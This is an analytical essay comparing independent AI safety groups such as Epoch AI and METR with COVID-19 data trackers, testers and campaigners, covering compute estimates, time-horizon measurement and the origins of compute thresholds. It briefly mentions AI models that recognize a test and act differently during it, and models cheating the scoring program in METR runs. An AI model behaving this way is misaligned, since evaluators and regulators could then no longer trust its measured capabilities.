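# Small independent organizations in AI safety compared with the outside groups of the COVID-19 pandemic

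## Which pandemic roles do AI safety organizations resemble, and what would count as influence?

Small organizations outside government and industry help oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some collect data on how fast AI systems improve. Others test companies' systems for dangerous abilities, or campaign for laws and for public commitments from the companies. Many began in 2022 or later and have at most a few dozen employees, while the largest companies they study spend billions of dollars a year.

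Groups similar in size to AI safety organizations did comparable work in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when official health bodies were slow to count cases, supply tests and speed up vaccine trials. Enough time has passed to see what those groups did and who relied on them. Comparing AI safety organizations with them can help show whether the AI organizations fill the same roles and whether they have changed any company's or government's decisions.

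### The gap in early 2020

The gap is easiest to see in the United States, where one federal agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), supplied the first test and was responsible for reporting national figures. The CDC began developing a test kit in mid-January 2020. An audit by HHS OIG, the inspector general of the CDC's parent department, found that public health laboratories could not verify that some of the kits they received worked. NPR (2021), drawing on an internal CDC report, described a poorly designed kit with erroneous instructions and reported a delay of weeks. The CDC did have a viable kit within two months of China publishing the virus's genome, which might have been considered quick in an ordinary year.

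Other forms of surveillance did not make up for the missing tests. Health departments already tracked how many people came to clinics and emergency rooms with respiratory illness, but the early COVID-19 cases did not stand out during flu season. *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19*, a CDC account of those weeks, reports that when Santa Clara County, California, tested patients at four urgent care centers between March 5 and 14, about 8% of those with respiratory symptoms had the new virus.

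Federal agencies also failed for months to track cases, tests, deaths and hospitalizations adequately, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, which dates the recovery to December 2020 and January 2021. In early May 2020 the CDC mixed the results of viral tests, which detect a current infection, with those of antibody tests, which detect a past one, making the country's testing capacity look larger than it was. Much of the trouble came from how agencies exchanged data. They had no common definitions, passed case data along by paper, fax and telephone, and often lacked the agreements they needed to do so, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Retracing Steps* (2021).

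Outsiders took up three roles in this gap:

- **Counting.** Volunteers assembled the figures that federal agencies did not publish. The COVID Tracking Project, launched from the magazine *The Atlantic*, gathered data on tests and patient outcomes from every state each day from March 7, 2020 to March 7, 2021, as UCSF's *The COVID Tracking Project Archive* records.
- **Testing.** Research laboratories looked for the virus themselves. The Seattle Flu Study, which had monitored respiratory disease around the city since 2018, began testing its specimens in late February 2020 and found its first positive on February 28, according to *Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States*.
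- **Campaigning.** Advocates pressed for decisions that officials were reluctant to take. 1Day Sooner spoke for people willing to join human challenge trials, studies in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers in order to test a vaccine or treatment. Nearly 40,000 people signed up, by the count in 1Day Sooner's *Mission, Goals & Principles*.

### What governments could see of AI in 2022

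An AI model is a computer program that gains its abilities by training on very large amounts of text, images and other data, instead of following rules that programmers wrote. A developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, that trains advanced models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a frontier model from 2022 would be far behind today's.

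A model's abilities come out of training, so even its developer has to test the finished model to learn what it can do. Two common measures of a model are training compute and time horizon. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, produced the model Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Some laws use training compute to decide whom they cover, and the amount above which a legal duty applies is called a compute threshold. Time horizon measures a model's abilities by the length of task, in terms of how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

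Developers also publish safety frameworks and risk reports. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a developer might promise to tighten its security before continuing. A risk report is the developer's assessment of the dangers its models actually pose. Neither document requires anyone outside the company to check it, which is one reason for government institutes that test AI models.

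In 2022 no such institute existed. The British government set up its Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, and *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes it as the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI. According to the Taskforce's first progress report (2023), its parent department had roughly 1,500 civil servants, but in June 2023 only one was a frontier AI researcher, a doctoral student who had paused his PhD to join that April. The few people with the right experience were "some of the hardest people to hire in the world", in the words of the Taskforce's chair, because AI developers wanted them too.

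Whittlestone and Clark (2021) had argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments also did not use measurements systematically to govern AI and relied on convening experts, which they thought too ad hoc and too slow. They drew the pandemic parallel themselves, arguing that COVID-19 had shown how policy depends on basic data about people's health and that AI policy had no equivalent. If governments did not act, they predicted, others would fill the gap, most likely bodies paid for by the private sector whose measurements suited narrow commercial interests.

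Others did fill it, though the money has come largely from philanthropy. Clark worked at Anthropic when he made the prediction, so he was writing about his own industry. The new Taskforce relied on these outsiders from the start. In its report, the Taskforce warned that without neutral testing AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Its first partners included ARC Evals (now METR) and the Center for AI Safety, both nonprofits. The Taskforce also depended on the developers for access to their models, which it had through commitments the prime minister had announced.

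Official capacity has grown unevenly since then. The Taskforce became what is now the UK AI Security Institute, which says it has over 100 technical staff. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, described the European Union's AI Office as the first regulator with binding enforcement authority over frontier AI, starting on August 2, 2026. The American institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a division of the Commerce Department. An Associated Press story of November 2026, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), described it as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. The PBS News version, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), said its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

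### Pairing the roles

Each pandemic role has a rough counterpart in AI. A trend tracker is an outside group that collects and publishes data on AI progress, and Epoch AI is the clearest case. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, volunteers began compiling information on hundreds of models in 2021. They turned the effort into an organization in April 2022. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* lists 13 staff and a $1.96 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. A job listing, Built In Boston's *Epoch AI*, now puts the staff at about 30.

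A third-party evaluator is an outside group that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims. Sometimes the outsiders work inside the developer with access like that of employees, which is called embedded evaluation. A developer may also have a contractual right to remove information from the evaluator's published report, called a redaction right. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and became independent in December 2023. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reported that METR had 30 people in April 2026. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments.

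Advocacy groups campaign for laws or company decisions. They range from small professional staffs to networks of volunteers who organize protests.

| Pandemic role | Pandemic example | AI counterpart | AI groups and founding years | Approximate size of one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting cases | COVID Tracking Project | Trend tracker | Epoch AI (2022), AI Futures Project (2024) | Epoch AI: 30 staff |
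| Testing | Seattle Flu Study | Third-party evaluator | METR (2023), Apollo Research (2023) | METR: 30 staff |
| Campaigning | 1Day Sooner | Advocacy group | Encode (2020), PauseAI (2023) | Encode: three full-time staff in 2025 |

The rows describe roles, and an organization can fill more than one. METR tests models for developers, but it also does a tracker's work by publishing the best-known chart of AI time horizons. Its president gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026. Epoch AI limits its role more strictly. It does not lobby or take positions on AI policy, according to its *Our funding*, though it might publish an estimate of how many developers a proposed compute threshold would affect. Such an estimate can matter a good deal to people drafting a law, whether or not Epoch AI intends it to.

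Open Philanthropy has also funded groups of both kinds. Its *1Day Sooner* records a $500,000 grant to the vaccine campaigners in May 2020, two years before the funder backed Epoch AI. Some of the resemblance may therefore come from donors favoring the same kind of organization in both fields.

This analogy needs to be tested row by row. Health officials can agree on what counts as a COVID-19 case, even if they often did not in 2020, but "AI progress" has no such unit. Some AI models can recognize a test and may act differently during it, which a virus cannot do. 1Day Sooner asked officials to let something happen sooner, while many AI advocacy groups ask for limits or delay.

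The gaps also had different origins. The CDC had a duty to detect and report outbreaks and performed it badly, while in 2022 hardly any government had given an agency the equivalent duty for AI. That difference affects how long the outsiders expect to operate. The COVID Tracking Project's managing editor said in March 2020 that its staff hoped every day that the CDC would "put us out of business", according to CJR's *The COVID Tracking Project is nearly gone*. METR, by contrast, says the world will need independent institutions as AI systems grow more capable.

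### What would count as influence

A group can be well known without having changed anything. Evidence that it has changed something comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest. To illustrate the grades, suppose a tracker recommends that developers report to the government any model trained with more than 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

1. **Citation.** Someone refers to the work. A minister mentions the tracker in a speech.
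2. **Use.** The decision-maker works with it. Civil servants run the tracker's dataset to see how many companies a reporting duty would reach.
3. **Adoption.** The group's wording, number or recommendation appears in the decision. The law sets its threshold at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
4. **A changed decision.** The decision would probably have differed without the group. Earlier drafts of the law contain a threshold ten times lower, and the officials who raised it give the tracker's analysis as their reason.

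Adoption of a group's proposal often doesn't prove that the group had influence. The officials may have settled on the number before the tracker published it, or both may have taken it from an earlier law. Likewise, a company may announce a policy that an evaluator recommended but that its own staff had already wanted for a year. Demonstrating influence therefore requires a dated decision, records or a statement from the decision-maker crediting the group's work, and no other cause that explains the decision equally well. The usual alternative causes are a public scandal, an election, pressure from a competitor, and other groups that asked for the same thing. Drafts from before and after the group's intervention are good evidence. A politician's thanks at a signing ceremony are weaker evidence, because thanks are easy to give and supporters expect them.

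Most groups advertise citations because they are easy to count. The COVID Tracking Project's *Our Analysis* lists citations in more than 1,000 academic papers, over 7,700 news stories, and at least 11 letters from federal lawmakers, as well as use by two presidential administrations. In April 2020 the White House reproduced one of the project's charts on its website. This record of citation and use is about as strong as one can be. It shows that officials relied on the data, but it doesn't identify an order or a budget that would have been different without the project.

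A larger citation count would not close that gap. People cite whatever is free, clear and readily available, and if one dataset had not existed, many of them would have cited another; Johns Hopkins University was also publishing national COVID-19 figures in 2020. People also cite work to support conclusions they already hold. For example, The Star describes how optimists take METR's time-horizon chart as proof that machines with general human-level skill are close, while people worried about catastrophe take it as proof of danger. Both groups add to the citation count, which doesn't show whether either changed its mind. Citation counts can also miss influence, because an evaluator that privately persuades a developer to fix a fault before release may leave no public trace.

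Even a group that did make a difference rarely deserves credit for the whole result. Take another invented case, a bill that would oblige developers to report serious accidents. Without a certain advocacy group, the bill has a 40% chance of passing. With the group's campaign, the chance is 50%. The bill passes, and over ten years it prevents 20 accidents. The group's expected credit is the change in probability multiplied by the effect:

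(0.50 − 0.40) × 20 accidents = 2 accidents

The campaign's expected credit is a tenth of the bill's effect, even though the bill passed. On average, the bill would prevent eight accidents without the campaign (40% of 20) and ten with it (50% of 20), so the campaign accounts for two. Its expected credit would be the same if the bill had failed, so a lost vote does not prove that a campaign was useless.

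A historian might instead ask how likely it is that the campaign tipped the vote, given that the bill passed. Suppose that in 100 such situations, the bill passes with or without the campaign in 40, passes only because of the campaign in ten, and fails regardless in 50. (This assumes that the campaign never costs the bill a vote it would have won.) The campaign then made the difference in ten of the 50 cases in which the bill passes. That is one in five, which is far from full credit but higher than the one in ten across all 100 cases.

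Several groups' claims of influence can't simply be added together. If a bill's chance of passing rises from 40% to 50% only when two groups both campaign for it, each group can truthfully say that the chance would have been ten points lower without its campaign. Their claims then total 20 points, twice the real gain. If either campaign alone would have produced the whole increase, neither group made a difference on its own, because the other would have raised the chance by the same ten points without it.

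Many decisions would also have come without outside groups, only later. In those cases, the groups can take credit only for the time gained. The CDC and its parent department were publishing good national data by January 2021, so the outside groups that compiled such data can claim credit for, at most, the months before that.

The 40% is a guess, because nobody observes what would have happened without the group, and the group's credit depends heavily on it. If the bill's chance without the campaign was 48%, the group gets credit for two percentage points; if it was 35%, the group gets credit for fifteen. Some groups do try to make this estimate. 1Day Sooner published a funding request to Open Philanthropy that explained how it accounts for its own causal impact, and the request brought in $3 million. Such an account is more informative than a list of citations, but 1Day Sooner had a financial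 stake in the estimate, and the decision-maker's own files usually contain better evidence.

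## How do trackers measure AI progress, and is it like counting cases?

The COVID Tracking Project grew out of two spreadsheets. In early March 2020, Alexis Madrigal and Robinson Meyer, journalists at *The Atlantic*, called every state to ask how many people it had tested, because federal officials could not give a national figure. They reported on March 6 that fewer than 2,000 people had been tested, while officials were talking about millions of tests distributed. Jeff Hammerbacher, an old friend of Madrigal's who had started the data team at Facebook, was also keeping a public count. Madrigal learned of it when Hammerbacher emailed to ask whether the journalists had used it. BloombergQuint's *Data Heroes of Covid Tracking Project Are Still Filling U.S. Government Void* describes the journalists' sheet as full of quotes from health officials, while Hammerbacher had set his up to become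 a database. They combined the two and expected to stop within a week or two, once the CDC published the numbers.

### Counting cases by hand

The project ended up running for a year. By November 2020 it had about 300 active volunteers and 30 paid staff. Every afternoon a volunteer "checker" copied figures from a state's website into a shared spreadsheet, a "double-checker" reviewed them, and more experienced staff settled the doubtful ones. The group entered nearly 800 data points a day from the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories.

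Duryee and Miller (2023), in *COVID Tracking Project records*, write that the project relied on volunteers because it was difficult to collect data automatically from dozens of health departments. In Hawaii, an extreme case, the lieutenant governor usually posted the hospital figures first on Twitter or Instagram, and one October afternoon the volunteers found them in an Instagram story, a kind of post that disappears. The project kept screenshots of its sources so that anyone could later trace a number to the page it came from.

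The states' numbers were not comparable, even when copied correctly. Some states counted only confirmed cases while others added probable ones, and most of the other figures had similar problems, according to 99% Invisible, a podcast that interviewed the founders. National totals therefore combined different kinds of counts. When deaths surged, the people who fill out death certificates also fell behind, so reported deaths lagged actual deaths. Volunteers could not fix these problems from outside, so they wrote structured notes on how each state reported each figure and, from April 2020, gave states letter grades for data quality. Ten states got an A or A+ at first, and by November, 40 states and territories did.

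The CDC eventually adopted much the same method. In late spring it assembled a team of more than a dozen people to copy numbers from state websites overnight and confirm them with the states in the morning. 99% Invisible reports that the CDC's own public tracker still differed widely from the testing numbers that states published. Mixing viral tests with antibody tests, as the CDC did that May, can produce such a gap. In April 2020 the CDC began building an electronic system for laboratory results, which took a little more than a year to reach every state.

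Meanwhile, federal officials used the count kept by the COVID Tracking Project's volunteers. Erin Kissane, the project's managing editor, began to suspect that Vice President Mike Pence was reading out rounded versions of its numbers at his press briefings. An administration report that used the project's data and charts later confirmed this. The project also lists the CDC, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Food and Drug Administration among its users. Federal lawmakers cited its data in letters demanding answers from government leaders and commercial laboratories. The project ended its daily updates in March 2021, after federal data had improved.

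### Estimating training compute

Epoch AI also keeps a large public database, which it says covers more than 3,200 machine learning systems from 1950 to the present, with columns for training compute, size, training data, cost and hardware. Unlike the COVID-19 case trackers, it has no official figure to copy for many of the cells. Developers of the most advanced models often keep the models' size and the amount of training data secret, so Epoch AI has to estimate these figures.

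For a language model, the standard estimate needs two numbers. The first is how many parameters the model has, meaning the adjustable numbers that training sets. The second is how many tokens, or words and pieces of words, it trained on. The rule is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the computer does per parameter for each token in training. Predicting the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about twice as many, or four more.

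Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An analyst who lacks either number can work from the hardware instead, multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run, the top speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips achieved in practice. For example, a developer might reveal that it used 10,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at 40% of that speed, the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 30%, it is about 2.6 × 10²⁵. Analysts usually have to guess the share, and where both methods are possible, they can use each to check the other.

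Both methods have limits. The token rule counts every parameter for every token, but many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time, so the analyst has to count only the active ones. Developers also now use a good deal of compute for further training after the initial training on text, and analysts can't work out how much from the number of text tokens.

Such errors matter less for the trend than for a single model. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that pace, an estimate wrong by a factor of two misplaces a model on the trend line by about five months. The same error could easily put a model on the wrong side of a legal compute threshold.

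Secrecy can also distort the record in ways that error bars don't show. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and at least a year later it was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI. Given years of fivefold growth, other developers have probably done larger runs but published too little for anyone to estimate their size, though it is possible that none have.

Epoch AI also looks for evidence that developers cannot easily hide. It uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the power capacity of AI data centers and when their construction will finish. For example, it estimates that the site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. This part of its work most resembles the COVID Tracking Project's, because the permits are public documents that someone has to find and compile. Estimating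 how much computing power each developer uses takes more inference, and Epoch AI publishes those figures as ranges.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Training compute measures only what goes into a model, so researchers use benchmarks to measure what the model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It stops being useful when the best models all get nearly full marks, which now happens quickly. Researchers then write a harder one, on which older models would score close to zero. As a result, there may be no test that usefully compares a model from 2021 with one from 2026.

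The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by linking benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which commissioned it. Each model gets one number for its capability. Each benchmark gets one for its difficulty and another, the slope, for how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The three numbers predict a score:

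log-odds of the score = slope × (capability − difficulty)

Log-odds are another way to write a percentage. A score of 27% has log-odds of −1, 50% has 0, 73% has 1, and 88% has 2.

In this invented example, two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so the model's capability is also 0. A newer model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts its capability at 2. The same model scores only 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. The newest model was tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 73%, which puts its capability at 4. The oldest and newest models are now on the same scale, although they were never given the same test. In practice, a computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once.

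According to Epoch AI (2026), the index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks, with at least four scores for each model. The calculation does not use models' release dates or training compute, so the steady rise in the index over time is a finding, as is the possible acceleration that Epoch AI spotted around April 2024.

Using a single scale means assuming that models differ mainly in general ability. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at reading images still gets one number. The units also have no meaning outside the index. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that combining so many benchmarks makes the measure harder to interpret. Ten points is a bigger gap than five, but an employer can't tell from the number which tasks the better model could take over.

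In Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that the organization's staff do in their own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee. This does not prove the index wrong, since the best available model can still fall short of a fixed standard, but it suggests that a top score does not mean a model can do a job.

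Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and collects other scores from third parties and from the developers, who benefit from high scores. It also builds benchmarks, including a set of research-level mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures tasks by how long they take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another, with only example files as a guide, takes about an hour. One of the longer tasks, making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

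METR then proceeds in three steps:

1. **Time people.** Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. The original study used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs 30 minutes and another needs 120, the length is 60 minutes.
2. **Run the model.** The model attempts each task several times, now usually six, and a program scores the results. Staff also check for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program.
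3. **Fit a curve.** METR finds the curve that best predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The point at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve is a logistic one, which means that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the length of the task doubles:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length in minutes)

Suppose the best fit for some model has a = 3.6 and b = 0.6. The equation then predicts:

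| Task length | log₂ of the length in minutes | Log-odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 8 | −1.2 | 23% |

This model's time horizon is 64 minutes, but it succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take about 13 minutes or less, a fifth as long. Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons of real models.

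In early 2025 the best models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes. The horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a little more than tripling each year. As with Epoch AI's index, the curve fitting does not use release dates, so the exponential trend comes from the data.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a model's time horizon measure how hard a task is for a person, though people often take them for how long the model can work on its own. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third,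 and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

The measured horizon also depends heavily on which people are timed. METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, like a freelancer on the first day. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A model with a one-hour horizon based on the contractors' times might have a horizon of only a few minutes based on the maintainers' times, and both figures would be correct.

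### Running out of hard tasks

To locate the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026 it was running short of tasks that models usually failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says she does not take the specific number literally. Her colleague David Rein wrote, in a post quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

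METR had introduced a larger set of 228 tasks that January, but this had not solved the problem because the set still held few very long tasks. METR (2026) used it to re-estimate the horizons of 14 models, and the new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Cotra notes that this happened more often with the long tasks.

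With so little data at the top end, small choices in the analysis began to matter. In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less, as METR (2026) explained in a note on its assumptions. By May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

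Outside statisticians Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem, with short tasks. They dropped the assumption that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount, and estimated the relationship from the data instead. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Their statistical model predicted success better on data not used to fit it, and they did not dispute the exponential growth.

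Forecasts based on the chart are less reliable. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four plausible trends to METR's data and finds that they match the past equally well but give very different forecasts. That is a good reason to treat the chart as a record of what has happened, and to ask anyone who extends the line for further argument.

### The November 2026 update

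METR published a new version on November 20, 2026, with much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focused on abilities that could speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

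The change in pace makes a large difference to forecasts. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and projected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. A horizon that starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours in a little over seven months.

Models did worse on tasks without a checkable answer. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. None of the designs was useful to the staff, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

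Because the new set has longer tasks, most of its human times are estimates. Paying several experts to spend weeks on every task would be slow and very expensive. The original measure was easy to understand because it was based on timing people, but the new one partly assumes how long they would take. There are also too few judgment tasks to show how fast models are improving at them.

### Which errors change the trend

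On November 29 a writer on the online forum LessWrong published a reanalysis that helps sort out which of these weaknesses matter. METR's original method treats each task's human time as if it were known exactly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for the fact that it rests on a few attempts, that some people fail, and that some times are guesses. In every version the doubling time moved by less than 10%. The horizons themselves moved much more:

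- If the human times are all off by as much as one skilled person typically differs from another, every horizon changes by a factor of 2.3, up or down.
- Counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If one person finishes a task in an hour and three give up, an hour is probably too low an estimate of how long it takes.

The trend holds up because an error that scales all the human times equally doesn't change the doubling time. Suppose three successive models have measured horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, the true horizons are half an hour, 1 hour and 2 hours, which still double with each model. An error of a factor of 2.3 is only about 1.2 doublings, so at a doubling time of four months, it shifts the date on which models reach any given horizon by about five months.

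COVID-19 case counts had the same property. If a state detects one infection in ten, its case count is far too low, but it still doubles when infections double. This holds only while the detected share stays the same. In the spring of 2020, states were testing more people each week, so cases could climb faster than infections.

METR's trend would go wrong in the same way if the error changed with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests that the people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled, and asks METR for the data to check this. If so, they would have finished sooner than an average professional, making the long tasks look too short, and true progress would be faster than the chart suggests. Estimated times could introduce an error in either direction. For example, if an expert guesses 80 hours for a task that takes 40, the newest models look better than they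 are, because they are the ones measured by the long tasks. The finding that doubling times are robust is therefore most convincing for the years in which METR timed most of its tasks.

The trend also may not apply to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. In Faisal's summary, the horizon for real tasks at an 80% success rate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, which is the more serious claim because a constant gap would not change the doubling time.

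Part of the gap is expected, because employees' tasks depend on background knowledge that METR deliberately leaves out, and because Naam's figures for the chart were converted from scores on Epoch AI's index. But a difference of more than thirtyfold is far too large to come from the human times alone. OpenAI, too, acknowledged that month that its models do worse on the work its employees give them than on the tasks in METR's original set. METR's chart is good evidence that models are improving quickly at well-defined software tasks. They are probably improving at messier work too, but the chart doesn't show how good they are at it or how fast they are improving.

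### Published numbers and inferred ones

Tracking AI resembles counting cases in its daily routine. Both kinds of group gather scattered information, put it in a common format, publish it for free and explain its flaws, but their raw material differs. The COVID Tracking Project collected counts that the states had already made, however inconsistently. A skeptic could check a number against the state's website or the project's screenshot of it.

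Epoch AI can offer that kind of check for a building permit or a published benchmark score, but not for the training compute of a secretive developer. In that case, a skeptic can follow the reasoning but has no official figure to compare with the result. METR produces its own raw data, because there was no existing record of AI time horizons to collect. To get a number, it has to choose tasks, hire people and run models, and different tasks or people would give a different number.

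Coverage is also less complete. The volunteers updated all 56 jurisdictions every day, while a single METR evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR tells readers not to treat its results as a full record of the most capable models, and in mid-2026 it had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. It publishes a model's horizon only after the model is public, so a developer's best unreleased system does not appear on the chart.

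## Have trackers' numbers changed what governments or companies do?

Some websites say, on thin evidence, that Epoch AI's data shaped the two best-known compute thresholds, 10²⁶ FLOP in the October 2023 US executive order on AI and 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act. If they are right, a group that started as a volunteer effort helped decide which companies the rules cover. Epoch AI's director did take part in later official work on how the EU should apply its threshold.

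### The origin of the compute thresholds

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act remains in force and presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks.

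Other people had proposed similar numbers before either text was final. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) describes several of these proposals. In April 2023 Jason Matheny of RAND, an American research institute, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that developers report any training run above 10²⁷ operations. Later that year Jeff Alstott, also of RAND, suggested 10²⁶ to another Senate subcommittee. The Future Society, a nonprofit, wanted to prohibit development above 10²⁶. Press reports from November 2023 suggest that EU negotiators may first have considered a threshold above 10²⁶ and then lowered it.

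Epoch AI's data could still have mattered, because OpenAI did not publish the training compute of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one. Anyone who wanted to set a threshold that covered GPT-4, or one a little above it, needed an estimate of this kind.

But a rough estimate would have been enough, because GPT-4 would still fall between the two thresholds if the true figure were half or twice Epoch AI's. Officials could also have used a 2023 report by outside analysts, which put the number of chips used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000, or asked OpenAI.

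The official texts don't show whether trackers' data influenced the threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu) sets the threshold and lets the European Commission amend it, but names no dataset. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, cites Epoch AI, but only for the cost of training a model that reaches the threshold (tens of millions of euros). That estimate dates from 2024, after negotiators had agreed on the threshold.

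Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, is a better source. He co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study of the threshold for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The study says that the 10²⁵ figure was "likely" meant to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting. Sevilla would have been well placed to know if the drafters had taken the number from Epoch AI, yet he and his co-authors were still inferring the drafters' purpose.

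The people involved also overlap, since Lennart Heim of RAND co-wrote both the history with Pistillo and the study with Sevilla. RAND's proposals may therefore draw partly on Epoch AI's data, or both may reflect what a small circle of researchers was already discussing. Epoch AI plausibly helped people choose the thresholds, but the documents show only that officials and scholars cited its estimates afterward, which is the weakest grade of evidence.

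### A third threshold, with its calculations attached

The AI Act places lighter duties on all "general-purpose" models but does not specify how much compute makes a model general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models that generate language, images or video, and explain the reasoning for it.

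An annex explains why. The Act's preamble treats models with at least a billion parameters as general-purpose, so officials estimated the training compute of eight models of roughly that size. One had 2.5 billion parameters and trained on 12 trillion tokens, which comes to:

6 × (2.5 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP

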